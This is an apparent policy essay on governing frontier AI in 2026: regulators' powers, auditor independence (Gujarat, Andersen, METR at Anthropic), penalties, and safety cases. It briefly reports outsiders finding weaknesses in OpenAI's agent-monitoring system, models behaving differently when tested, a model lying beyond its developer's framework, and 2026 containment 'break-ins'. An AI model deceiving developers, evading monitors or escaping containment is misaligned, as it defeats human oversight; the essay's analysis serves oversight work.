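The EU AI Office has the legal power that the other two lack. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, and to fine companies that refuse. Its main constraint is staffing. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that just over 40 people worked in its safety unit. Christoph (2026) considers the office badly under-resourced in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose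 models by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it was struggling to fill senior posts, including the head of the safety unit.

The office has at least begun to use its powers. The trade publication Forkast reports that on 29 August the office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The office had issued no fines in the first month, but a month is too short to judge its commitment.

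| | American centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus a temporary loan | £66 million | – |
| Staff | Under a third of the UK institute's | Over 100 technical staff | Over 140, with over 40 in the safety unit |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, often before release | Can demand it, mainly for models on the EU market |
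| Can order a model off the market | No | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Publishes its assessments | Stopped in June 2026 | Yes | – |

The body with the best record of finding faults can't act on them, and the body with the power to do so is still hiring staff. The American centre is weak at both finding faults and acting on them, although it is closest to the companies.

### How much restraint leaders want

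The American government can act against an AI model even though no federal agency has a general power to halt a dangerous one. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. But Transformer reports that the outcome for Mythos and Fable depended on a struggle among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders with access to the president. The centre's tests seem to have had little influence. Companies can't plan for decisions like these, and the public can't tell whether they rest on evidence of danger.

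In June the president also ordered a voluntary system for examining models before release. The administration finalised its testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. At the end of September the White House chose the voluntary accord.

On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leader is national intelligence director Jay Clayton (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), a former regulator who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Crowell & Moring, the other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026)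 adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. These officials are senior enough to get things done, but the Force's stated aim is to keep America in the lead, and its first task is to write a report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

The Force has given the accord deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, so this is progress, though the White House announced no penalty for missing a date. The Justice Department has its own task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says it will advise on proposals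 that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force's main targets are people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents and fraudsters.

Congress has been more willing to strengthen the testing centre, but not by much. A draft bill would have authorised $100 million for it. Lawmakers then tried to put more money into a narrower bill, but a spending rule limited them to $20 million. The November 2026 elections may change this. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* gives an early count of at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats for the Democrats. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts they will investigate the companies' dealings with the administration. An investigation can uncover documents, but a new law would still need the president's signature or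 a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

European leaders have also hesitated. By early 2026, Britain had passed no law giving its institute compulsory powers. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, but not the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic worry about losing investment to each other and to China, so they face competitive pressure similar to the companies'.

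### A government that abuses its power

Governments may do too little about AI, but they could also use their power over it to punish critics, reward friends or watch their citizens. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted by Olson, does not want "a few humans in control of intelligence", and that objection applies to government officials too.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon illustrates this worry. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which could cost it a great deal of business. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case.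 The courts gave Anthropic partial protection within weeks, but a smaller company might not have been able to afford the litigation.

Defenders of regulation reply that divided powers make abuse harder. A legislature can define the grounds for halting a model, a regulator can be required to publish its reasons, and a judge can overturn a decision that falls outside those grounds. Voters can also remove a government, but not a company's founders. But these limits work badly when the government acts in secret. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration, through its choice of officials, is framing model safety as a matter of national security that needs discretion and secrecy. Judges tend to defer to governments on national security, and even legislators may not see the evidence.

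Whether a government can be trusted depends largely on which powers it gets. A government that can only stop a model for a fixed period, on stated safety grounds, can seriously harm a company but can't easily use the model for its own purposes. A power to dictate how a model behaves would be more dangerous, because officials could influence what hundreds of millions of people read. Export controls that a few advisers can impose without published reasons offer little protection against either kind of abuse.

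Leaving the power with companies doesn't remove the problem. Rost judges each arrangement by whether the people it affects can challenge, review and override its decisions. He rates voluntary commitments by AI companies as failing, the EU's AI Act as strained and the FDA's regulation of AI devices as adequate. These are one man's ratings, but people wronged by a regulator can usually appeal to a court, while people put at risk by a developer's release of a model often don't find out in time to object.

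### Whom the public trusts

Americans doubt both sides. The Pew Research Center and Gallup asked representative samples of adults these questions:

| Pollster, dates and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 12–18 August 2024, 5,410 US adults | How much confidence do you have in the US government to regulate AI effectively? | 62% had little or none |
| Pew, same survey | How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% had little or none |
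| Gallup, 25 April–5 May 2025, 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or should AI develop as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% chose rules and 9% chose speed |

The table shortens the wording of the questions. The three-point gap between government and companies in Pew's survey is too small to mean much. The polls suggest that people can want rules without having much faith in the people who would enforce them. This is reasonable if they think the companies would behave worse without rules.

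Trust also depends on which government is regulating. In the first half of 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% trusted the US and 27% trusted China. Among Americans, 44% trusted the US and 47% did not. Republicans, whose party held the White House, were more trusting than Democrats, so some of these answers probably reflect feelings about the president more than knowledge of the FAA or CAISI.

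All these surveys predate the break-ins of 2026, and opinions may have shifted since. When Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% of Americans chose independent experts, far more than chose either the government or the companies.

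## Can outside evaluators take the place of trust?

Most Americans want independent experts to test AI, but somebody has to choose those experts, pay them and decide what they may see. The best evidence on how much these choices matter comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The auditors of Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required factories in its dirtier industries to submit an environmental audit every year. A private auditor visited the plant, measured the pollution in its smoke and waste water, and reported the readings to the state's pollution board, which could close the plant or cut off its electricity. The state licensed the auditors and limited how long each could work for the same plant. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation was likely to lose the client. The fee was also often less than a careful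 audit would have cost.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the board's help. They describe the two-year experiment, which covered 473 plants, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They left about half of the plants under the old rules and made these changes for the rest, which they picked at random:

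- Each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, whom it could not replace.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a fee from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

The engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors chose numbers that would let the plants pass.

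Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful about the plants assigned to them than about the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution from the plants also fell by a modest amount, about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

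The economists introduced random assignment, the central fee and the repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The plants also faced a regulator that could punish them. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a later experiment in which the same economists arranged extra inspections at some Gujarati plants. The inspectors found more violations, but the board reserved punishment mostly for extreme ones, and average pollution barely changed.

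### Andersen and the audit regulator

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. Andersen's partners knew that Enron's accounting was aggressive. In February 2001 they met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year, and kept the account. The next month, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an in-house expert at Andersen who had objected to some of Enron's methods, Andersen took him off the account.

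Enron went bankrupt that December, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents as investigators closed in, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then Andersen's clients had left and the firm had collapsed.

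Andersen's reputation was worth far more than any one client, but that wasn't enough to keep the firm honest. The partners who dealt with Enron had their own careers to think about, and those depended heavily on Enron. Peer review didn't help either. American accounting firms inspected each other at the time, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable review about a month after Enron's bankruptcy.

Congress replaced that system in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. A levy on those companies pays most of the board's costs. The same law banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and had a committee of independent directors choose the auditor. The company still pays the auditor's fee, so the reform did not go as far as the one in Gujarat.

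The accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux found evidence in 2016 that inspections by the US audit board help. Auditors in countries that let the board's inspectors in were more willing to warn that a client might go out of business than auditors in countries that kept them out. But the board still found serious gaps in 46% of the audits it examined in 2023. This figure probably overstates the problem, because inspectors look for risky audits.

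The inspectors themselves were not always trustworthy. KPMG, another large accounting firm, hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. It then improved its paperwork for those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

These cases suggest asking who chooses an AI evaluator, who pays it, what it can see, who decides what it publishes, and who checks its work. METR, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol and helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, has the closest access any AI company is known to have given an outsider. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters article carried by CNA. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level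 access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest. METR has also carried out a separate study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which began earlier and had different terms:

| | Access | Approval to publish | What Anthropic can redact |
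|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier (such as the nonprofit SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Needed | – |
| Middle tier | More information | Not needed | Some information, but the evaluator can challenge this publicly |
| Highest tier (METR's embedded team) | Close to an employee's | Not needed | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can challenge this publicly |
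| METR's separate study of AI progress | Sensitive internal data and staff interviews | Not needed for its overall conclusions | Any non-public information |

The embedded team's terms are fairly good compared with Gujarat's old system. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's own practices. If Anthropic redacts something, METR can say publicly that it disagrees, without revealing the redacted material. A company that falsely claimed secrecy to hide an embarrassing result would therefore risk a public dispute.

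The day before the announcement, METR had proposed conditions for this kind of work. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because employees may be less candid in front of a manager. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR has also promised to describe the scope and limits of its work in its report.

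Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Yet both had publicly supported independence for evaluators, as an opinion article in the Financial Express points out. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open in the talks. Anthropic deserves credit for accepting better terms, but the episode shows that evaluators have to negotiate their independence with the company they will evaluate.

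OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators too, but by mid-October only Anthropic had announced a team. OpenAI has allowed shorter projects, including one in which METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR had found weaknesses of the same kind at Anthropic in March, so outsiders can evidently catch problems that a developer's own staff have missed.

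In September OpenAI also published a voluntary procedure for reporting incidents, in which outside auditors would help with the more complex cases. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes Henry Papadatos of the campaign group SaferAI, who welcomed such steps but didn't think relying on the companies' goodwill was enough.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But a bank inspector works for an authority that can fine the bank and demand documents, and the bank can't ask the inspector to leave. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic could end the arrangement, much as the investment banks could leave the SEC's programme. Ending it would attract attention, though, so the invitation does make Anthropic slightly more vulnerable to the people whose trust it wants.

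### What METR found in eleven weeks

This kind of access allowed METR to run a separate study, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, of how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement was due to AI. These questions matter because a developer whose models speed up its own research may have less time than it expects to prepare for dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR published its findings on 5 November. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

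Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate was less certain than the confidence interval might suggest, since METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times that rate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within the team. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than most real work.

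METR was confident that Anthropic hadn't simply started to increase its computing power faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough guess that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, AI would by that guess account for about 7 of the extra 9 points. Staff mostly used the models as assistants, and METR understood that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

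In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same amount. A company that wanted to impress investors could have published the figure without that warning.

Access also changed the main result. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure by including models unavailable outside the company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once but not sped up in general. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

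METR's second report of 5 November reviewed what Anthropic had written about the same subject in August. METR read the public version of Anthropic's risk report and a private one, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports. Only someone with access to private information could have found this.

This doesn't show that Anthropic lied. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the August report acknowledged AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR's later figures don't contradict that statement. In the example above, the score rose 19 points with AI and would have risen about 12 without it, which is less than double. Some of METR's evidence was also newer. But METR found that the report as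 a whole gave too mild an impression, and readers can't tell by how much, because the redactions kept METR from giving its more detailed estimates.

METR had already criticized Anthropic on the subject in May, when it found that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. An evaluator afraid of losing access would probably have put this more gently, so METR's record is some evidence of its honesty.

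METR's finding of faster progress is weaker evidence of its independence than it may seem. Anthropic began selling shares to the public two weeks later, with a business plan built on AI that improves AI, so investors could well have taken the estimate as good news. METR's finding that the company's own report had understated the acceleration was more awkward for the company, because it concerned Anthropic's candour.

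### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's terms for the study let it remove anything that wasn't already public. METR could state its overall conclusions and say that it had relied on evidence it was not allowed to show, but it conceded that the public would have to depend on its judgement more than was ideal.

Anthropic's redactions covered some of the most important questions. METR saw no sign that a bottleneck in computing power, data or research methods would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it was not very confident in this conclusion. Thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so an outside expert who suspected that METR had missed one would have little chance of showing it.

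Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was investigating. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but said the company was still weighing the costs and benefits.

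The argument that publishing details could give rivals a roadmap is strong. If Anthropic has found a training method that doubles its pace, publishing the method could double everyone else's. But the argument is strongest for the most alarming evidence of acceleration, since that evidence is also likely to be the most useful to a rival. Anthropic decides what to withhold, even though it profits from secrecy and is the subject of the study. Even if it always decided in good faith, nobody outside could confirm this.

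The Financial Express article suggests a better arrangement, in which an independent reviewer with security expertise decides what to leave out of the public version. The evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any serious disagreement would stay on the record. A second evaluator could also read the full evidence in confidence and publish whether it agrees with the first. Neither step would reveal Anthropic's secrets to rivals, though both would require Anthropic to trust a few more people with them.

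Outside evaluations can be published without such heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The study examined whether the companies' agents might misbehave. Such findings can embarrass a company, but they are less useful to a competitor than knowing what made its research faster.

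McCandlish points out that the study of acceleration is separate from the embedded team, which has narrower redaction terms, so it would be unfair to judge the embedded arrangement by how much Anthropic removed in November. But those terms could also lead to disputes. For example, they let Anthropic keep model architecture secret. If METR thought that a change in architecture explained a sudden improvement, it could complain in public but couldn't show readers why the change mattered.

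### Who checks METR?

METR does not charge for risk assessments, so unlike Andersen it doesn't depend on fees. METR's *Featured Research* says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Donors pay its other costs, and they committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times the yearly budget of the American government's testing centre.

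METR depends on developers for access. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped cooperating, METR could still test public models, but it couldn't do its most valuable work. An evaluator can be aware of this without any threat from a developer. Gujarat's plants lost their influence over auditors because they could no longer choose them. But Anthropic still chooses METR, and the signatories of the White House Accord will choose their own auditors.

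Someone other than the company's management could choose the outside evaluator. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August risk report, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so. The trustees' choice wouldn't be fully independent, but they own no shares in Anthropic and would find it easier than its managers to pick a severe critic.

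Personal ties may be harder to deal with than financial ones. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. Another person left Anthropic to work at METR. Critics also object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement to find the best ways of doing good using evidence, whose members have long worried about AI. These links might make an evaluator too friendly to researchers who share its views, or too ready to believe that disaster is near. The companies reply that the field is small and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to examine one.

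Working alongside the staff could make this worse. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. But Chiodo also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them can't get anything done. One partial solution is to rotate evaluators regularly. American law makes the partner in charge of a company's audit step down after five years, and AI evaluators could move much sooner.

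Some White House officials would prefer evaluators from outside the safety movement, such as established businesses, but these may have stronger commercial ties to the developers. Anthropic is already working with Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude. This doesn't show that Faculty's work is biased, but it gives Faculty's parent company a stake in Anthropic's success, as the auditor Andersen had in Enron's.

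METR's methods also have critics. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes its best-known work, the measurement of time horizons. Witkin argues that many of the tasks are unrealistic, partly because a computer has to be able to score them, and that METR estimated how long people take to do them from a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR had already acknowledged that the tasks were unrealistic. Witkin could make these criticisms because METR had published its methods and much of its data, but nobody can examine its study of Anthropic as closely.

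An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers therefore have some reason to be careful about what they let evaluators store on their own systems.

### Too few people and no second measurement

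Six people can't watch everything at a company whose agents write most of its code. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in development, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. Few people have those skills, and AI companies can usually outbid a nonprofit for them. Evaluators can use AI to read more, but the reviewers of the Hugging Face incident said the AI they used was often unreliable.

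Models that act differently when tested are also harder to evaluate. Chiodo wants auditors to study models without the models detecting it. Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt doubts that sampling ordinary conversations is enough, because it won't reveal new problems before they happen. An evaluator embedded in a company can at least read logs of a model's everyday work there as well as run tests. The prospect of outsiders reading such logs helped bring Anthropic's fourth break-in to light.

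Gujarat's engineers could check a reading by putting an instrument in the same chimney and comparing the results. Checking an AI evaluator is much harder. Two honest teams can get very different results from the same model if they use different software around it, as ARC-AGI-3 showed. No instrument could measure what share of Anthropic's progress is due to AI, so METR estimated it by judgement, mostly from data that Anthropic had collected about itself.

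Parts of the Gujarat design could still work for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could assign the evaluators. Random assignment would make little sense with only two or three qualified teams, but the body could swap those teams between companies every year. Another team could repeat a fifth of the tests with the same software and settings. These repeat tests would expose an evaluator who had recorded a test carelessly or not run it at all, though they wouldn't settle every question of judgement.

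### Levels of assurance

An AI audit may be anything from a week of tests on a finished model to months inside the company. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and his colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The levels run from short audits that take much of what a company provides on trust to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as an early goal for the most advanced ones. The fourth is meant to be strong enough for countries to rely on in a treaty.

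A scale like this would make it harder for a company to advertise a brief test as a thorough inspection. It would also help readers weigh METR's projects. METR had far more access for its study of acceleration than for a typical test before release, but Anthropic supplied most of the data, so the study couldn't have ruled out determined deception. Nothing suggests that Anthropic deceived METR. The study is valuable even without such a guarantee, but a treaty that limited the pace of AI development would need stronger proof.

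The levels describe how sure an auditor can be, but they don't set out what a company must do about a bad result. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for compressing two years of AI progress into one. The comparison isn't exact, because METR used a more recent baseline than the policy does and warned that progress in 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. METR can dispute that analysis, but Anthropic will decide whether it has crossed its threshold and what to do if it has, whereas in Gujarat the pollution board made that decision.

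## Which laws and liabilities would turn a promise into a duty?

Gujarat's pollution board could make that decision because the law let it close a factory. Frontier developers already have legal duties in California and the European Union, and will have them in New York from January 2027. A company that doesn't want to obey these laws will compare the cost of obeying with the cost of getting caught.

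### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). If a company gains G by breaking a rule but has a chance p of paying a penalty F, breaking the rule costs it p × F on average. A company that cares only about money will obey if p × F is greater than G.

Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. At that rate, it takes in $1 million in under eight minutes. A fine of 3% of its annual revenue would be $2.1 billion, which it takes in over about 11 days. If skipping a required safety test let it launch a model early and gain $500 million, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if punishment were certain. A $2.1 billion fine would, as long as the chance of punishment was above about 24%. If the chance was only 10%, the fine would have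 to be more than $5 billion.

Even a small fine may hurt a company by more than the amount it pays, because an official finding that it broke a safety law could drive away customers and help investors sue. But the company may still think the risk is worth taking if a rival is about to overtake it.

Better detection can deter as much as a bigger fine. In the formula, raising the chance of punishment from 10% to 50% has the same effect as multiplying the fine by five. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to care about incident reports, whistleblowers and embedded evaluators, even if none of them can punish anybody.

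But a company that searches its own records raises its chance of being punished. Anthropic found its break-ins by looking for them, and a large fine for each one would have been a reason not to look. American aviation partly solves this problem by usually letting pilots avoid a penalty if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. An AI law could similarly punish a company much less for problems it reports than for problems it hides or never checks for.

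### The laws in force

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act (most capable general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |
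| Who checks | An emergency office receives reports and the attorney general can sue | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | The EU AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody under this law | Nobody under this law | The European Commission, within the EU |

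New York's legislature first passed maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, and the governor negotiated them down. Even $30 million is less than four hours' revenue for a company earning $70 billion a year.

The two American laws turn some promises into duties, because the state can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework. In August 2025, xAI released a model that lied more often than its framework allowed, and it faced no legal penalty. California could now fine it up to $1 million for a similar breach. But a company writes its own framework, so it can avoid that risk by promising less. Anthropic's thin compliance document for California suggests that this is already happening. Thezvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game.

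California's definition of a serious incident is also narrow. It mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophe. It also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit it. The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so a developer could plausibly have argued that it didn't have to report them.

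Of the three laws, only the EU's lets officials take a model off the market, and its penalty is large enough to matter. But violations are hard to detect, because the AI Office is short of staff and its powers mainly cover models on the EU market, not unreleased ones.

Illinois has chosen to require audits. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report an auditor's misconduct. Another California bill, SB 813, would set up a commission to license private verifiers, and would give companies that passed their checks some protection from lawsuits. Thomas (2026) objects in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that joining would be voluntary, so the bill wouldn't stop a careless company from undercutting careful ones. The protection could also do harm if verifiers competed for clients by being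 lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did.

California announced further proposals in November that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Broken promises and consumer law

Consumer law can also make a public promise binding. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers about something that matters to them, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 and accepted an order to improve its privacy practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, roughly a month's revenue, for breaking that order.

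An FTC case against a developer that ignored its own safety framework could work the same way, but slowly. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking a later order, which took seven years in Facebook's case. State attorneys general can enforce similar laws, and some can seek fines without a prior order. California's law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total could be large for a company with millions of customers.

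However, a prosecutor would have to show that the promise was misleading. That is hard if the policy says the company may change it, as Anthropic's did. Consumer law therefore works best against a company that secretly breaks a promise still posted on its website.

### An industry regulator with legal powers

Every American brokerage firm must belong to a self-regulatory organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, and it can fine members or ban them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and must approve its rules. Members can appeal against a punishment to the SEC and then to a federal court.

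Thomas wants a similar body for AI, built from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that included every major frontier developer except xAI when he wrote. Congress would require every company above a certain size to join and would create a new agency to supervise the body. Each company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency.

He describes how this might work for a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to submit further safety tests before release. If it released the model without them, the industry body could suspend the model and fine the developer. If the body did nothing, the agency could sue.

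This design improves on the nuclear industry's INPO because careless companies couldn't stay out, and the law would protect members from antitrust claims when they agreed on safety rules. It could also keep up with the technology better than a statute. FINRA's minor rule changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes often take a few months.

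In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA, and by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Its main job would be to test models before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change a company's behaviour. Among other things, someone has to make the company fix the problems they find. FINRA can do that because brokers can't trade without registering with it. A standards body that companies could leave would be more like the SEC's failed voluntary programme for investment banks.

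FINRA has more than 3,000 members, but an AI version might have a dozen, all of them powerful. Thomas acknowledges that they could dominate their own regulator, and he replies that a few companies are also easier to watch, whereas Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. This is only partly reassuring, because an inspector could have exposed Madoff by checking whether his trades had taken place, but no equally simple check can show what a frontier model will do.

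### Licensing and safety cases

Under most of the laws in force, officials have to show that a company did something wrong. Licensing instead requires the company to persuade the regulator that its product is safe enough before going ahead. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Before a platform can operate, the regulator must now accept a safety case in which the operator identifies the major hazards and explains how it controls them.

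Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four arguments that an AI developer could use in *Safety Cases* (2024):

- Inability: the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: the model might try, but the safeguards around it would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause a catastrophe but won't.
- Deference: AI advisers that are more reliable than people have judged the model safe.

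Developers have mostly argued that their models are unable to cause serious harm, which is the easiest claim to test. This argument becomes harder to make as models improve, and Anthropic has already said that it can no longer make a strong one about biology. Arguments from control depend on the kind of containment that failed in 2026. Arguments that a model is trustworthy must account for the possibility that it behaves better when it detects a test. A strict regulator might therefore reject every safety case for the most capable models. Supporters of licensing could reply that a model shouldn't get a licence if nobody can show it is safe.

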